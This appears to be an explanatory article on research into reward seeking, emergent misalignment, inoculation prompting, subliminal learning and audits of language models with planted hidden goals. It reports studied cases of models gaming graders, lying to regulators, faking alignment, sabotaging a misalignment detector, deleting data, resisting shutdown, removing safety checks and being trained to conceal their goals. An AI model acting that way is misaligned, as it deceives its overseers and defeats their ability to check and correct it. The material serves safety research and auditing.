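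Tests of honesty showed the same pattern. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, although it couldn't finish the task without it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Some documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and others implied the opposite. The early version behaved much the same with either belief, but the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded.

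### Checking the measurement

Nobody knows how reward-seeking o3 was, so the researchers also tested models whose tendencies they knew better. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. The trained version's average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A gap of 86 could mean that one copy used comprehensions 93 per cent of the time and the other 7 per cent. A second model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less after similar training, which matched Redwood's impression that it had not learned the hacking as strongly.

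The researchers also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On a set of short Python tasks, the gaps for each version favoured the authority it had learned to please. This is good evidence that the method can detect a strong tendency deliberately trained into a model, but weaker evidence that it can measure a subtle one that emerged by itself.

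The size of a gap is hard to interpret. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points, which could mean that ordinary training had already made it somewhat reward-seeking, or that the method tends to produce a positive gap. A gap of zero would also be ambiguous, since a model that ignored both authorities would get the same result as one that gave them equal weight. The trend over training comes from one run of one model, which had not yet received the safety training that developers add before release.

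If the trend holds more widely, ordinary tests of good behaviour will become less informative. Punishing a reward-seeking model for lying may only teach it that this grader penalises lies. In the extreme case, called deceptive alignment, a model has some other goal and behaves well under supervision so that its developers won't change it. The grader gap can't identify such a model, because a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect another goal would both follow the grader.

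### Goals or bundles of habits?

Saying that an agent "seeks" reward suggests that it has a goal, meaning that it represents some outcome and chooses actions because it expects them to bring that outcome about. Alternatively, training may reinforce many separate habits, each tied to particular situations, and the "goal" may be only an observer's summary of them. These two kinds of agent could behave identically in training.

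In several of the experiments, the agents' behavior looks more like habit than pursuit of a goal. In another game that Langosco and colleagues studied, agents earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. In training, chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect them all. Sometimes an agent even spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had. A planner that understood what keys were for would hardly do this. Similarly, an agent that uses web search on a school arithmetic problem because of a label seems to be reacting to the label rather than pursuing a goal.

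Saying that a model pursues a goal can also add nothing to a description of its behaviour. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the model asks for the values of two unknown variables and then works out a sum. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" They describe the misgeneralised goal as asking the user at least one question before answering, but it would be just as accurate to say that the model has a habit of asking a question first.

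The two views make different predictions about new situations. If an agent has a goal, it should act differently when its beliefs about how to reach that goal change, even if the new actions were never rewarded. If developers block one way of cheating, it should look for another, including ways it never encountered in training. If the agent instead has a bundle of habits, its behavior should transfer poorly to unfamiliar tasks and depend on superficial details such as the wording of a prompt. Developers could then remove the habits one at a time, though they might have to find a great many.

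The late version of o3 fits the first of these predictions for goals, because its behaviour followed its new beliefs about the grader. This isn't quite conclusive, since training could instead have given it a very general habit of doing whatever it has read that graders reward. But a habit general enough to cover both coding style and honesty would be hard to tell apart from a goal in practice, and would cause many of the same problems.

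Evidence on transfer is mixed. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* found that models trained on minor hacks also became more likely to hack in other contexts, including some where hacking required serious harm and evading oversight. This counts against the models having learned only narrow habits, but they may have learned a broad habit rather than a goal. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, reports that hacking transferred between problems much more readily in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models than in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. The answer may therefore differ between models, and the o3 results suggest it can also change during a single training run.

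## Why can training on a narrow task change behaviour elsewhere?

A model that learns to cheat on some programming tasks and then cheats on others is repeating the behaviour that earned it rewards, but training can also change behaviour unrelated to the task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means that they trained the finished model a little more, on a small dataset that contained only insecure code. The model also began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model recommended dangerous acts to users and argued for getting rid of humanity.

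Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues use the term only when fine-tuning increases harmful behaviour outside the training domain and the model hasn't simply become less capable. A model trained on bad medical advice doesn't qualify just by giving more bad medical advice.

### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues used 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and showed that it isn't specific to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and mathematics. A version trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested crimes to a user who needed money quickly. Versions trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.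 When the researchers mixed right and wrong answers, mild misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health answers were wrong, but for code it appeared only once 75 per cent were wrong.

Smaller models can behave the same way. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful advice, then asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times. A language model judged the answers. The table shows how many answers the judge considered both coherent and misaligned.

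| Model | After bad medical advice | After bad legal advice | After bad security advice | After good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% | 0–0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% | 0–0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% | 0–0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 0% |

The good advice came from the same three domains, so learning about medicine or law was not enough to cause the change.

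*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), however, reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Rates also depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off for counting an answer as misaligned. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models for eight kinds of bad behaviour and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. For example, the insecure-code models of Wang and colleagues were more likely to express a desire for control, while the bad-advice models were more likely to give users harmful advice.

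### Old bird names and other surprises

The trait that spreads need not be harmful. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, training on outdated names for birds led a model to answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes how to test for such an effect. The researchers ask a model questions, such as what year it is, that mostly don't mention the trait, and a second model judges whether the answers show the trait.

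They also mention that a dataset of business skills Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the deployed model more dishonest, although the data looked like ordinary training material. Anthropic used what it learned to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

To study such effects on a larger scale, Ye and colleagues built a system that searches for ordinary-looking datasets that produce unexpected behaviour. It found 6,575, covering eight behaviours that included resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers looked at examples from 64 datasets and tried to predict a behaviour that each would cause. They were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A leading language model was right 86 per cent of the time, so the datasets contained clues that people missed.

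### The persona account

The leading explanation starts from how language models learn to predict text. The text comes from many kinds of writer, including villains and comedians, and a model has to predict how each would continue. We can picture its predictions as a mixture:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(c)\,p(y\mid x,c)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $c$ is a persona, and $p(c)$ is the weight the model gives to that persona. Training on insecure code has to make insecure answers more likely. It could do this by changing how the usual assistant writes code, or by giving more weight to personas that would write such code anyway. Changing the persona weights also changes the answers to every other question.

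Suppose a malicious persona starts with a weight of 0.1 per cent and the usual assistant has the rest. The malicious persona writes insecure code half the time, and the usual assistant does so 1 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, each insecure answer multiplies the odds of the malicious persona by 50, so after three such answers its weight is about 99 per cent. Real training adjusts parameters gradually and needs many more examples, but the calculation shows how a narrow dataset could bring out a whole persona. Training on outdated bird names could similarly bring out a nineteenth-century persona, because somebody who uses those names is more likely to be writing in that century.

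On this account, the context of an example should matter. If a user asks for flawed code to show to a class, a well-meaning assistant is as likely as a malicious one to provide it, so the answer doesn't change the odds that the assistant is malicious. Domingues and colleagues list the intent implied by the data as a separate explanation for emergent misalignment, but the two explanations are compatible.

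### Looking for personas inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for such personas with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often tell what a feature represents from the text that activates it. Out of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, the researchers picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad answers. They then artificially strengthened each one, a technique called steering, to see whether this changed the model's behaviour.

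The most effective feature, called the toxic persona, responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several other effective features represented sarcasm. Some reasoning models rewarded for bad answers even mentioned a persona, such as a "bad boy", in their written reasoning.

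Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four open models. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, more than any of their bad-advice datasets had. Only a fifth of the features that the researchers had picked for their meaning induced misalignment, though randomly chosen features almost never did. Steering with some of the features that strongly induced misalignment also did not reliably remove it from a fine-tuned model. These experiments show that a feature can cause misbehaviour, but fine-tuning may cause it in other ways too, so a single evil character inside the model is probably too simple an explanation.

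Models may learn these personas from human writing, but training on such writing does not always bring them out. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions from a website. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers caused a smaller amount. The question-and-answer format may therefore matter more than whether a person or a model wrote the text.

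### Other explanations

The chemistry result also fits a simpler explanation, that any further training can make a model forget some of its safety training. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so it had little to forget. Training it on bad advice made it broadly misaligned to a similar degree as the ordinary version, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

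Another possibility is that "give harmful answers" is easier to learn than "give harmful answers about car maintenance". Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found the general solution both easier to reach and more stable, which would make emergent misalignment a case of simplicity bias. They trained on risky financial advice and varied the size of the training steps over time to try to steer training away from the general solution. None of these schedules produced a model that learned the advice equally well but behaved much better elsewhere. This explanation is compatible with the persona account, since moving towards one persona may be what makes the general rule easy to learn.

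Training for too long may also change behaviour outside the narrow task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports experiments in which models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of the task performance.

Some results may partly reflect superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it was highly sensitive to such features. Reassuringly, Wang and colleagues nearly removed the misalignment from an insecure-code model with 35 training steps of four correct answers each. But when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length, most of the apparently rapid recovery in their own experiments disappeared.

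### From reward hacking to sabotage

The bad answers in these datasets were deliberate. Developers are more likely to cause the problem by accident, if a model learns to reward hack during training and this leads to worse behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in 2025. They gave a pretrained model descriptions of ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its prompt or in synthetic documents it was trained on. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, in which the cheats worked.

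The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a model that learned to cheat, as expected. Although nobody had trained it to deceive or sabotage, it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment.

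Anthropic reported three remedies. The first, preventing the cheating, removes the cause, but developers can't easily block every hack. The second, RLHF, worked only partly at first. The model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming, and more varied safety training did better. The third, inoculation prompting, gives the model permission to cheat during training.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found milder effects in versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Neither model gave any misaligned answers on the main test, but both were more likely to claim results from tools they didn't have, and to remove safety checks when doing so helped with a task.

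### Attempts to repeat the result

Outside researchers can't repeat Anthropic's experiment exactly, because the company has not released the model or the training tasks. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to approximate it with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of gpt-oss on competitive programming problems with three built-in ways to cheat. In some runs, they described the cheats in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In others, they first trained the model on roughly 70,000 synthetic documents about the cheats.

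The models that saw the cheats in their prompts mostly learned to use them. Of those that had only read the documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither gpt-oss model did. The table shows how often the cheating Olmo models misbehaved on four tests, with two training runs for each model.

| Model and run | General questions | Questions about its aims and values | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
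|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the misconduct is in the last column. A comparison model, trained the same way but with the cheats disabled, helps show how much of the misconduct came from cheating. The overall increase was clear for Olmo 32B but less certain for Olmo 7B, whose comparison model had also become somewhat misaligned. These rates are low for a claim of broad misalignment, but Olmo may be hard to misalign. When Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 32B on insecure code, as in the original experiment, its overall score rose by only about 4 points.

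In June 2026, another group reported an experiment that used reinforcement learning alone, with no documents or hints about cheating. They trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on varied programming tasks that the models could cheat on. Both models discovered cheats on their own and also used them on some unfamiliar tasks. However, the training made essentially no difference on Anthropic's tests of wider misconduct. Fine-tuning on bad examples did make both models broadly misaligned, so they were not immune.

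The synthetic documents could explain part of the disagreement. A model trained on thousands of articles about "reward hacking" may treat separate tricks as signs of a single trait and associate that trait with untrustworthy characters, while a model that finds the tricks by itself may learn them only as useful techniques. In the British experiment, the documents alone made Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b more misaligned before they had a chance to cheat. But Anthropic saw no increase from the documents alone, so the documents can't be a complete explanation.

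The number of cheats also differed. Golechha and colleagues suspected that their models had only memorised three tricks, and that a greater variety would cause more misalignment by forcing a model to learn something more general. The June experiment used a greater variety of cheats and found less misalignment, which counts against this idea, although it also used different models. Those models had already received their developers' full training, including safety training in at least some cases, whereas Anthropic started from a pretrained model. Larger models, or models with a firmer sense of their own character, might also be more likely to go from "I did something bad" to "I am bad". No experiment has yet changed just one of these factors while keeping the rest of Anthropic's set-up.

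### Why permission can limit the spread

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model. For example, a developer who can't prevent cheating might tell the model during training that cheating is fine. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique in four settings and found that models learned less of the unwanted behaviour without losing much of the intended skill. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that adding a single system prompt to the training data can be enough for the technique to work.

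Part of the reason may be that the request leaves less for training to change. In supervised training, the penalty on an answer is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. If the model would cheat 1 per cent of the time without being asked, a cheating answer has a penalty of 4.6, and training strongly increases the probability of cheating. If the prompt asks for cheating and the model already complies 80 per cent of the time, the penalty is 0.22. This fits with what Wichers and colleagues found: a prompt works better as an inoculation if it strongly brings out the behaviour before training.

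The persona account adds another reason. A model that cheats with permission is behaving like an obedient assistant, so the cheating doesn't strengthen a malicious persona, whereas a model that cheats after a strict warning is behaving like one that ignores instructions. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's results followed this pattern, with the least misalignment under prompts that encouraged cheating and the most under prompts that forbade it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a 75 to 90 per cent reduction in the misalignment that follows reward hacking. Anthropic now uses the technique when training Claude, as a precaution against hacks it hasn't noticed.

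The later experiments do not show the same pattern. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six different prompts and found the most misconduct with the inoculation prompts, although the differences were unclear. The June group told its models the reverse, that cheating was unacceptable. The models briefly stopped cheating, then resumed, but did not become more misaligned in other ways.

Inoculation also depends on the model keeping what it learned under the training prompt separate from its ordinary behaviour. According to *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), the unwanted behaviour can still appear under unrelated prompts, and inoculation can interfere with learning the desired behaviour. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that earlier fine-tuning without a system prompt can make what the model learns later spread further beyond the prompt used to train it. Companies often fine-tune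 models in several stages, so an inoculation that works in a single experiment may be less reliable in practice.

### Traits that readers can't see in the data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that never mention it. A "student" model acquires the trait by training on the output of a "teacher" model that has it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with data that included sequences of numbers, which passed on traits such as a preference for a particular animal. Reading such data may not reveal the trait, whereas someone who reads a dataset of insecure code can see that something is wrong with it.

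One of the methods that Ye and colleagues used to build their collection shows how this can happen. It starts with an ordinary dataset and a teacher whose system prompt $s$ tells it to have the trait. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ then gets a score:

$$\log p(y\mid s,x)-\log p(y\mid x)$$

A positive score means that the teacher is more likely to give an answer when it has the trait. The method keeps the highest-scoring answers and discards the rest. Suppose the trait makes each answer it keeps 5 per cent more likely. Nobody would notice this in a single answer, but over 1,000 answers the scores add up to about 49, so the teacher is roughly $10^{21}$ times as likely to produce the whole set with the trait as without it. Training on the whole set can pick up this combined signal.

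Removing suspicious examples may not help. In another method, the teacher writes short answers to general questions, then a keyword filter and a language model remove any answer that hints at the trait. The remaining answers can still pass the trait to a model trained on them. Ye and colleagues found that such methods were better at passing on preferences than more open-ended behaviours.

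## How can a hidden proxy be found?

Reading a dataset does not reliably show what a model will learn from it, so investigators also have to examine the model after training. Some methods test a specific suspicion, such as that a cow detector relies on grass. Others can be used when investigators have only a general worry that something is wrong, but these methods take more work and their results are harder to interpret.

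### Changing one feature

The most direct method is a stress test of the suspected feature. If $f(x_i)$ is the model's output for example $i$, and $x_i'$ is the same example with the feature changed, the average effect over $n$ examples is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f(x_i)-f(x_i')\bigr]$$

To find a hidden proxy, researchers can change one thing a model might rely on and check whether its behavior changes. They do this when they swap the markers on X-rays, withhold the images from a medical exam, or give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader.

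Suppose an investigator edits photographs to test the cow detector on every combination of cow and background. The table gives invented figures for the average probability the detector assigns to "cow".

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 97% | 35% |
| No cow | 80% | 5% |

Grass raises the detector's probability by 62 points when there is a cow and by 75 points when there isn't. A cow raises it by only 17 points on grass and 30 on sand, so the detector uses both cues but relies mostly on grass. Editing the image could also affect the output, for instance by leaving a visible edge around the sand. To check, the investigator can replace the grass with different grass and see whether the probability still drops.

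A model may still use a feature even if removing it has little effect. For example, a detector might answer "cow" whenever it finds either grass or a fence. In a picture with both, removing one doesn't change the answer. The investigator would have to remove them together, and with 30 suspected features there are already 435 pairs to try.

The more serious limitation is that somebody has to list the features first. For example, a person would edit out a photographer's signature only after noticing that some pictures have one.

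### Maps of what affected the output

Attribution maps can suggest features to test. They score each part of an input by its estimated contribution to the output, and usually display the scores as colours over the picture. A simple version multiplies each input value by the slope of the output with respect to that value:

$$A_j=x_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

If the model is $f=2x_1+0.5x_2$ and both inputs equal 1, their scores are 2 and 0.5, which add up to the output, 2.5. In a deep network the slopes change with the input values, so the scores are only approximate, and different ways of calculating them can produce different maps.

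In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used such maps to study what they called Clever Hans behaviour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites their work as finding that image classifiers relied on photographers' tags embedded in the pictures. A map can reveal a cue like this to someone who wasn't looking for it, because a highlighted tag in the corner is plainly not part of the object.

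A tag is an easy case, though, since it is small, stays in one place and doesn't overlap the object. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations of this kind can miss spurious cues that the user doesn't already suspect. This could happen because a map shows only where the model found its evidence, and the user has to work out what the evidence was. Image sharpness, which predicted the diagnosis in one early collection of COVID-19 X-rays, has no particular location for a map to highlight. If a detector relies on a cow's colour instead of its shape, the map will highlight the cow, and the user may conclude that the detector is working as intended.

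### Probes, and whether the model uses what they find

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an output. A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to predict some property of the input or the answer from these activations. If $h$ is the list of activations, the probe estimates the probability of the property as

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

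where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Investigators train $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples and leave the model itself unchanged. If the probe then does better than guessing on new examples, the activations contain information about the property.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, studied models that confidently answer questions about missing images. They wanted to know whether a model might also ignore an image it does have. The answer alone can't show this, so they ran every question with and without its image. They labelled an answer given with the image a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words when the image was removed, and genuine if the model then said that it couldn't answer.

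A probe could score well on such labels just by recognising which topics tend to produce mirages. To prevent this, the researchers reworded each question four times and looked for questions where one wording produced a mirage and another didn't. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained on these matched pairs, over three benchmarks combined. Guessing would be right about half the time.

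| Classifier | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-32B-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Linear probe on the change in activations when the image is added | 91.8% | 77.4% |
| Classifier that sees only the words of the answer | 64.9% | 52.2% |

The linear probe beat the classifier given only the words, so it was probably detecting more than the wording. But when the researchers trained on all their examples instead of matched pairs, the words-only classifier did better on both models. A probe is itself a trained model, so it can also learn a shortcut. The high scores in the second row also call for caution. That probe compares activations with and without the image, and the label depends partly on whether the model said it couldn't answer without the image, so the probe may be detecting that statement.

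Even a perfect probe can't show whether the model uses the information. Suppose a model's output is $3h_1+0h_2$, and $h_2$ records whether there is grass in the picture. A probe can detect the grass from $h_2$ without error, but changing $h_2$ has no effect on the output. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their main result is correlational. To show that a model uses a piece of information, investigators have to apply the first method inside the model, by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

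A probe also needs labelled examples, so the investigator must already have a property in mind. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers also used to look for personas, don't have this requirement. They approximate the activations as a sum of learned features:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the pattern of activations for feature $i$, and $a_i$ is how active the feature is on this input. Training penalises both the error in the approximation and the total activity, and the second penalty keeps most $a_i$ at zero. Nobody chooses the features in advance, but with a million of them, investigators need a way to decide which to interpret.

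### A model with a planted goal

In an alignment audit, investigators examine a model for goals that its developers didn't intend, even if it seems to behave well. They can only check whether an audit has succeeded if somebody knows the right answer. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, therefore trained a model to have a particular goal and asked four teams to find it. (By "objective" they mean a goal that the model acts on, rather than the quantity that training optimises.)

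The researchers started with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, and invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, whatever the dish, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They trained the model on synthetic documents that treated these errors as real. Many of the documents referred to an imaginary Oxford study. The researchers then used example answers and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit 47 of the errors.

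The model also began to exploit the five errors that this second stage had left out, as well as new ones described in a prompt. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks. When the researchers asked about a different article, the model sometimes put an unnecessary code block in its answer. It adopted such preferences more often when the article attributed them to reward models than to mathematicians or academic reviewers, so suggestibility alone doesn't explain the results. A version trained without the synthetic documents showed much less of this behaviour.

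These results suggest that the model had learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. At first it sometimes admitted this, so the researchers trained it not to. One of the 47 errors was that reward models severely penalise any admission that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour, and the reinforcement learning included prompts designed to make the model confess.

### How the teams searched

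The teams knew nothing about the goal or the 52 errors. To succeed, a team had to attribute the model's odd behaviour to errors in reward models and identify more than 90 per cent of them. Three teams received the model's parameters and samples of its training data. The samples included 4.5 million text sequences, and about 450 of these (0.01 per cent) were synthetic documents about the errors. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

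| Team | Access | How it found the documents | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parameters and data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Parameters and data | Sparse autoencoder and prefilled answers | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Parameters and data, no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers and keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and answers only | Did not find the goal | over 14 | over 70 |

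Team 1's single researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and inspected the features that became active. One of them responded to text about errors in reward models, which led the researcher to the documents. Team 2 took a longer route, first cataloguing the model's strange habits, such as adding film recommendations to unrelated answers, and then examining the features that were active when those habits appeared.

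Team 3 used prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. The team began answers with a fake private note that included the words "I should remember not to mention". Over hundreds of attempts, the continuations mentioned reward models and the Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for. The team also found the documents through an unintended clue, because the language model that wrote them kept reusing the same invented names.

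Team 4 identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours. It noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but never found the behaviours' common cause. Marks and colleagues think the team had too many hypotheses to consider. Without the data, for example, it couldn't rule out that developers had trained each odd habit separately. Access to the parameters was probably less important, since Team 3 had it but never used it. The task was possible with prompts alone, because the model would list all 52 errors if someone asked it about the Oxford study by name, but Team 4 never learned of the study.

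The times are weak evidence of which method is fastest. Teams 1 and 2 began as one team, and the organisers split it after one member had solved the problem in 90 minutes. The 90 minutes is therefore the fastest result from a larger group. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers, also advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

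### What the sparse autoencoder added

After the game, Marks and colleagues tested the techniques again with the answer no longer secret. They found that Team 1 could have managed without a sparse autoencoder. When they used Team 1's sentence as the query in a semantic search, which ranks texts by similarity in meaning, one of the synthetic documents came 20th among millions of texts. The search used a small separate model and needed no access to the model under investigation. Team 1's feature may therefore have responded to the sentence's topic rather than to anything the model was concealing.

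In other cases the autoencoder did better. If an investigator notices chocolate in an omelette recipe and searches the data for similar text, they find more recipes. But when the researchers inspected the features that were active while the model wrote such a recipe, they found a feature about reward-model errors. Two such features were also active more than 90 per cent of the time when the model began its answer, even for ordinary questions.

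The researchers strengthened and weakened these features to see whether they affected behaviour. This changed how likely the odd behaviour was, but strengthening a feature sometimes made it less likely instead of more. The features stood out only when the researchers made large changes and ignored the direction of the effect. Anthropic's summary describes the features as causally responsible for the chocolate. They clearly had some causal influence, but the unexplained direction of the effect makes it hard to say what they contributed.

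Researchers also tried to get the model to reveal its goal in writing. Prefilled answers like Team 3's mentioned reward models or training from human feedback 11 per cent of the time. When the model continued a passage about "the assistant" outside the usual chat format, 11.4 per cent of the continuations revealed important information. When it wrote the user's side of a conversation, 1.2 per cent of the conversations did. When random noise was added to its activations, the rate always stayed below 1 per cent.

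### A replication that hid its goal better

Techniques that rely on the model's own words may not work on a model that is better at concealment. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, using the same synthetic documents. Before they trained the model to hide its goal, it revealed the goal both when it wrote the user's side of a conversation and when it continued text outside the chat format. Afterwards, it almost never revealed the goal in either setting. An automated interrogator also failed to get the model to admit the goal, even when the researchers had told the interrogator what the goal was.

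The researchers then tried a sparse autoencoder that other people had trained on the original Llama model, which had never seen the synthetic documents. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the model's answers, one became active just where the model exploited an error, for example when it quoted a country's population in brackets or added a needless decimal place. In the original model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology. The researchers knew what they were looking for and did not run an auditing game, so they can't say whether an investigator would have recognised the feature's importance.

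### Letting models do the auditing

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore built an agent that could chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. According to *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), the agent solved the auditing game 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. If its runs were independent, 17 runs would have about a 90 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer, but someone would still have to distinguish it from the wrong ones.

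Comparing tools requires more than one planted goal. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising only Anthropic's researchers. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to teach the model not to confess it. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run and succeeded if any was right.

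| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text continuation, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Test conversations from another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

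Without a second model to write the prompts, the three best tools did no better than ordinary chat, because the agent used them too little or used them badly. Other tools distracted it. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. One model's answers were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when they discussed specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features about regulation and criticism of government.

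Relevant evidence did not always lead the agent to the right hypothesis. In a model that cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder found features about competitive programming. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Petri's summaries of another model described it becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, which the agent mistook for sycophancy.

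Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models, averaging 51.3 per cent on the easiest type and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. The hardest models had learned the behaviour from example conversations rather than documents, and their training had explicitly penalised confessions. For these models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A tool that works on one kind of planted behaviour may therefore fail on another.

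### When averages hide the evidence

Anthropic also tested a lighter version of the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless models for comparison. Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to review the results and classified all five correctly.

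On its own, the automated audit exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It gave high scores to individual conversations in which the other two sabotaged something or said they intended to, but these were too few to raise the averages much. If 10 out of 2,100 conversations score 10 and the rest score 2, for example, the average is only 2.04. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. This was a fairly easy test, since the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

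### The cost of finding an unsuspected proxy

The methods differ in what an investigator needs at the start and in whether they can reveal something nobody had thought of.

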